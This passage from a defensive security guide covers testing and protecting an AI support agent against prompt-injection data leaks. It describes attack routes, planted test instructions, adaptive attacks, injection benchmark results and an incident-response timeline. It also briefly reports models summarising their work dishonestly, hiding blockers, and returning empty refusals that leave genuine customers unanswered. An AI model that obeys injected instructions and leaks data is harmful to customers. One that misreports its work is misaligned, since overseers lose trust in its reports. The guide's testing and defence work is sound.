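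An attacker can also extract a secret one character at a time, so that no single answer looks dangerous. The prototype estimates how much each answer reveals and blocks further answers when the total reaches a set budget. In 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, it detected 90% of these slow leaks, compared with 12% for a filter that judged each turn separately. The estimate for one turn can't exceed about 4.1 bits, so reaching a 10-bit budget takes at least three turns. Most of the missed attacks came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the budget. Starting a new conversation also resets the total unless the company stores it for each user.

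The prototype doesn't check structured tool arguments for credentials, which Chauhan and Revankar call "a severe structural blind spot". Nearly everything the support agent sends out is an argument in a tool call, including chat posts, search queries and pull requests, so its most important leak routes go unchecked. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many of the agent's leaks the prototype would catch. Chauhan and Revankar recommend running the decoy search and the leak score on each call's arguments before the application sends it. The support company can run the decoy search in its broker, which already receives every call.

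## Testing the controls and responding to a leak

Decoys also make good test data. Before the support agent handles real tickets, the company can put fake secrets in test accounts, plant test instructions wherever outsiders can write, and check whether anything leaks.

### A test plan for the support agent

The tests need a payment sandbox, a separate chat workspace, a database of invented customers and a test organisation on the code host. The agent should have the same tools, permissions and broker rules there as in real use. Each private source holds a unique value, so a leaked value can be traced to its source.

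| Connector | Synthetic secret | Where the test instruction goes | Matching harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team chat | Fake password in an internal support channel | Message in a channel shared with customers | Answer a question from that channel |
| Payment service | Invented billing name | Note on a test payment | Say whether a refund went through |
| Customer database | Invented customer with an unusual illness | Text of a support ticket | Tell a customer where an order is |
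| Code host | Decoy cloud key in a private repository | Issue on a public repository | Summarise the issue for an engineer |

Each test instruction is written to make the agent send private data through one of five routes: a shared chat channel, an emailed receipt, a public comment on the code host, a web request to a domain the company owns, or a DNS lookup of that domain. The company should include routes it believes it has closed. With four places to plant an instruction, five routes and 15 wordings for each combination of place and route, the plan has 4 × 5 × 15 = 300 attack runs. All four secrets are present in every run, so the company doesn't need separate runs for each secret.

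Each attack run has a matching harmless run with the same ticket, payment and question but no test instruction. The test should also include other harmless tasks that look suspicious, such as a customer's request to send her own receipt to a new email address. If the controls block those too, they are stopping ordinary work along with attacks.

Each run starts with an empty memory. A smaller set of tests should plant an instruction in one session and check for a leak in a later one.

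The company can test the broker's rules without a model. A short script can try to request a refund above $100, post a customer's record to the wrong channel, or use one connector's token with another. Each attempt should fail every time. The test shows whether the rules would still block these actions if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote.

### Counting leaks and finished tasks

To count leaks, the tester checks the places where leaked data would arrive: the shared channel, the test inbox, the public repository, and the logs of the company's web and DNS servers. The tester should also search for encoded and split copies of each secret. A person or a second model should look for rewordings of the invented illness.

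The agent's own account of what it did isn't good enough evidence. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 summarised its coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases in Anthropic's tests, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for "blocker deception", which is when a model fails to mention an obstacle that stopped its work. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as reporting that it sent a message the broker had blocked.

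Blocked attempts need their own column in the results. They show that the model followed the hostile instruction and that only the software prevented a leak. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Setup | Runs in which data left | Runs with only blocked attempts | Harmless tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No broker rules or label checks | 12 of 300 (4%) | 0 | 285 of 300 (95%) |
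| Broker rules and label checks on | 0 | 12 of 300 (4%) | 264 of 300 (88%) |
| All outbound tools blocked | 0 | 12 of 300 (4%) | 96 of 300 (32%) |

The last two setups have the same leak rate, but the agent finishes far less work when it can't send anything. Reporting the leak rate alone would make them look equally good.

Real models can also get similar safety scores in different ways. The security vendor Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. When Opus 4.8 noticed an injected instruction, it usually explained the problem and declined. An empty response also prevents a leak, but a customer with a genuine question gets no answer and staff don't learn about the attack. Reco's figures come from attack tests, so the company still needs the harmless runs to see how often a model would fail an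 ordinary customer.

### What no leaks in 300 runs proves

If each run independently has a chance *p* of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 runs, this gives 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*.

| Runs | Leaks | 95% upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
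| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Even if 300 tests produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, an attacker who filed 100 similar tickets would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one leak.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which is why the plan above uses 300 different wordings. If the company reused the same 15 wordings everywhere and the result depended only on the wording, the 300 runs would count as only 15 independent tests. The upper limit would then be about 18%, even with no leaks.

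The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, on the same model, connectors and settings. The company should repeat the tests whenever any of these changes.

### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can change a wording that fails and try again until something works, rather than choosing at random from the company's 300 wordings.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied this kind of pressure to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). Some defences changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others retrained the model or added a detector.

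The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote a hostile text, scored how close it came to succeeding, and used the score to write a better one. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. In the original tests, which mainly used fixed attacks that took no account of the defence, the reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

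These attackers had advantages that a stranger filing a support ticket may not have. Some of the automated methods need access to the model's internals, and others need many attempts with feedback on each. But a patient attacker can often rent the same model, build a similar agent and practise in private. The support company would see only the final ticket, so a limit on tickets per customer might not help.

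More recent figures show how much repeated attempts matter. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

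If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts about 86% of the time. The actual rate was still below 86% after 200 attempts, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others. A company therefore can't use an average success rate to predict how many attempts its own agent will resist.

The company should therefore supplement its 300 runs by giving a skilled tester several days to find a leak. The tester can have the broker's rules, the tool descriptions and the result of every failed attempt. The report should state how many attempts the tester made and which control, if any, finally failed. If the tester finds no leak, an attacker with more skill or a larger budget still might.

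### AgentDojo and its older scores

AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES, combines ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. In a banking test, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, and the file containing the bill also contains an attacker's instruction to send money to someone else.

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. AgentDojo reports how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so during an attack, and how often attacks reach their goal. The company's own test plan also relies on checking what happened instead of reading the agent's answer.

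Its older scores come from models that companies have largely stopped using. Many attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in Costa and colleagues' 2025 test, while almost none succeeded against GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 in the multi-agent version Peters-Gill and colleagues ran in 2026. The two tests differ, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much models improved, but the old results clearly overstate how often the same attacks would work today.

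The newer scores can instead understate the risk. AgentDojo's standard attacks have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models to resist them. A low score may mean only that a familiar wording no longer works. AgentDojo is still useful for building tests because researchers can add new tasks and attacks.

### Results for current models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a newer benchmark that adds attacks to long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, a collection of office tasks, and based the attacks on ones it had found in its security research. An attack counts as successful if the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as leaking data, running ransomware or making unauthorised changes.

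| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

PromptArmor ran all the models at medium effort and reports "k=5" for the results, which probably means it ran each case five times. Runs of the same case aren't independent, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the published margins. Even the published ranges for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so the table doesn't show which of them is safer.

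Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than the older Kimi K3, and the difference is large enough to matter. A company that switched to the newer model for better performance could make its agent easier to attack, which is a good reason to rerun the 300 tests before changing models.

PromptArmor says its benchmark is the only one it knows of that has produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a company relying on other benchmarks would have seen perfect scores for a vulnerable model. PromptArmor chose the attacks and has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a successful attack still shows that the model is not immune.

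The developers' own tests are harder to compare because each uses a different design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), updated on October 7, includes a section on prompt injection. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. It failed against about one indirect attack in 35 and one direct attack in 10,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in GPT-5.6. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the support agent because tickets and payment notes are outside content.

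Digital Applied reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in a coding test succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. A buyer should ask whether such a figure is a percentage of attempts or of scenarios. If each independent attempt had a 0.41% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

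Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, Fable 5's sister model, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports. FrontierBreach reports the same 10.0% for Opus 5 as for Fable 5.2. A good result on the developer's tests therefore doesn't replace testing the whole agent.

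### A leak from start to finish

The company should write and practise its response plan before a leak happens. A thief may try stolen keys within seconds, so an alarm should be able to stop the agent automatically.

Suppose an employee has left a file of 40 customer records, three of which mention medical needs, in an internal support channel where an engineer once posted a code-host token. On December 1, a customer's ticket contains an injected instruction, and a new chat tool has gone into use without a label check. The agent posts the file and the token in a channel shared with a partner company.

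| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | The agent posts the file and the token |
| 14:12 | Someone uses the token to copy a private repository |
| 14:19 | The thief tries a decoy key from the repository, which raises an alarm |
| 14:20 | The alarm stops the agent's sessions and scheduled tasks, and the broker starts refusing its requests |
| 14:24 | An engineer finds the token's name in the code host's log and revokes the token there |
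| 14:30 | The engineer saves the logs, ticket, memory and channel post, then hides the post |
| 14:45 | The security team confirms that the file describes real customers |
| 15:20 | The team replaces a real deployment key that was in the copied repository and checks how anyone has used it since 14:12 |
| 17:00 | The team lists everyone who received the post and asks the partner about copies |
| 18:30 | The team restores the agent's memory from a copy made before the ticket arrived |
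| By December 4 | The company notifies the regulator and the customers at high risk |

Stopping the agent prevents further posts, but the thief can still use their copy of the token. The engineer has to revoke the token at the code host, which controls whether it works. Deleting it from the chat or the company's vault would leave the thief's copy working. For an OAuth connection, the engineer must revoke the refresh token as well. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even after it is revoked, so the engineer should also send a harmless request with the old token and confirm that the service refuses it.

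The engineer revokes the token first because the thief is already using it. The engineer then saves the records before hiding the post, because some chat services discard a deleted message or its list of readers. For the same reason, the company should disable the agent's account instead of deleting it.

The team has to replace the leaked token and every secret stored in the places it could open, such as a deployment key. It then has to do the same for anything those secrets could open. The service's logs can show which secrets the thief used, but the team should replace the unused ones too, since the thief may be saving them for later.

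Hiding the post only keeps it from people who haven't read it. By 14:30, the chat service may have sent the post's text to members' phones and inboxes, and the partner may have an archive or an agent that reads the channel. The thief also has a copy of the repository, and earlier copies elsewhere may contain the same keys. The team can ask the partner to delete its copies and confirm this in writing, but it can't make the customers' medical needs secret again.

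The agent may also have spread the injected instruction by saving it to memory, copying it into an internal wiki page, or passing it to another agent. The team can use the audit records to find everything the agent wrote after reading the ticket, and remove or quarantine it. Before restarting the agent, the team should run the original ticket in the test accounts with the label check fixed, then add variations of the ticket to its regular tests.

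### Who the company may have to notify

The duties depend on where the customers live, what leaked and what kind of company holds the data. These official rules could apply to the example:

| Rule | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
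| Article 34 of the GDPR | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Tell those people without undue delay |
| Section 1798.82 of the California Civil Code | Theft of certain unencrypted data about California residents, such as a name with medical information | Tell the residents within 30 calendar days of discovery |
| Item 1.05 of Form 8-K of the US Securities and Exchange Commission | A listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | File within four business days of that decision |

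If the 40 customers live in the EU, the company probably has until 14:45 on Friday, December 4, to notify the regulator, which is 72 hours after it confirmed the breach on Tuesday. Counting from the 14:19 alarm is safer, because a regulator might decide that the company should have known by then. The GDPR lets a company send its first notice before it finishes investigating and add details later.

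The three customers whose medical needs leaked have the strongest case for a direct warning under Article 34. The company may decide to warn all 40 customers, because someone who has a customer's name, address and order history can write a convincing fraudulent message. In the notice, the company should tell customers what leaked and what to watch for.

The GDPR also requires a company that handles the records for another business to tell that business about a leak without undue delay. Contracts with partners and payment providers may set shorter deadlines.

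These rules also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches. The response plan should therefore name a lawyer who checks the current text and can be reached on the day of a leak.
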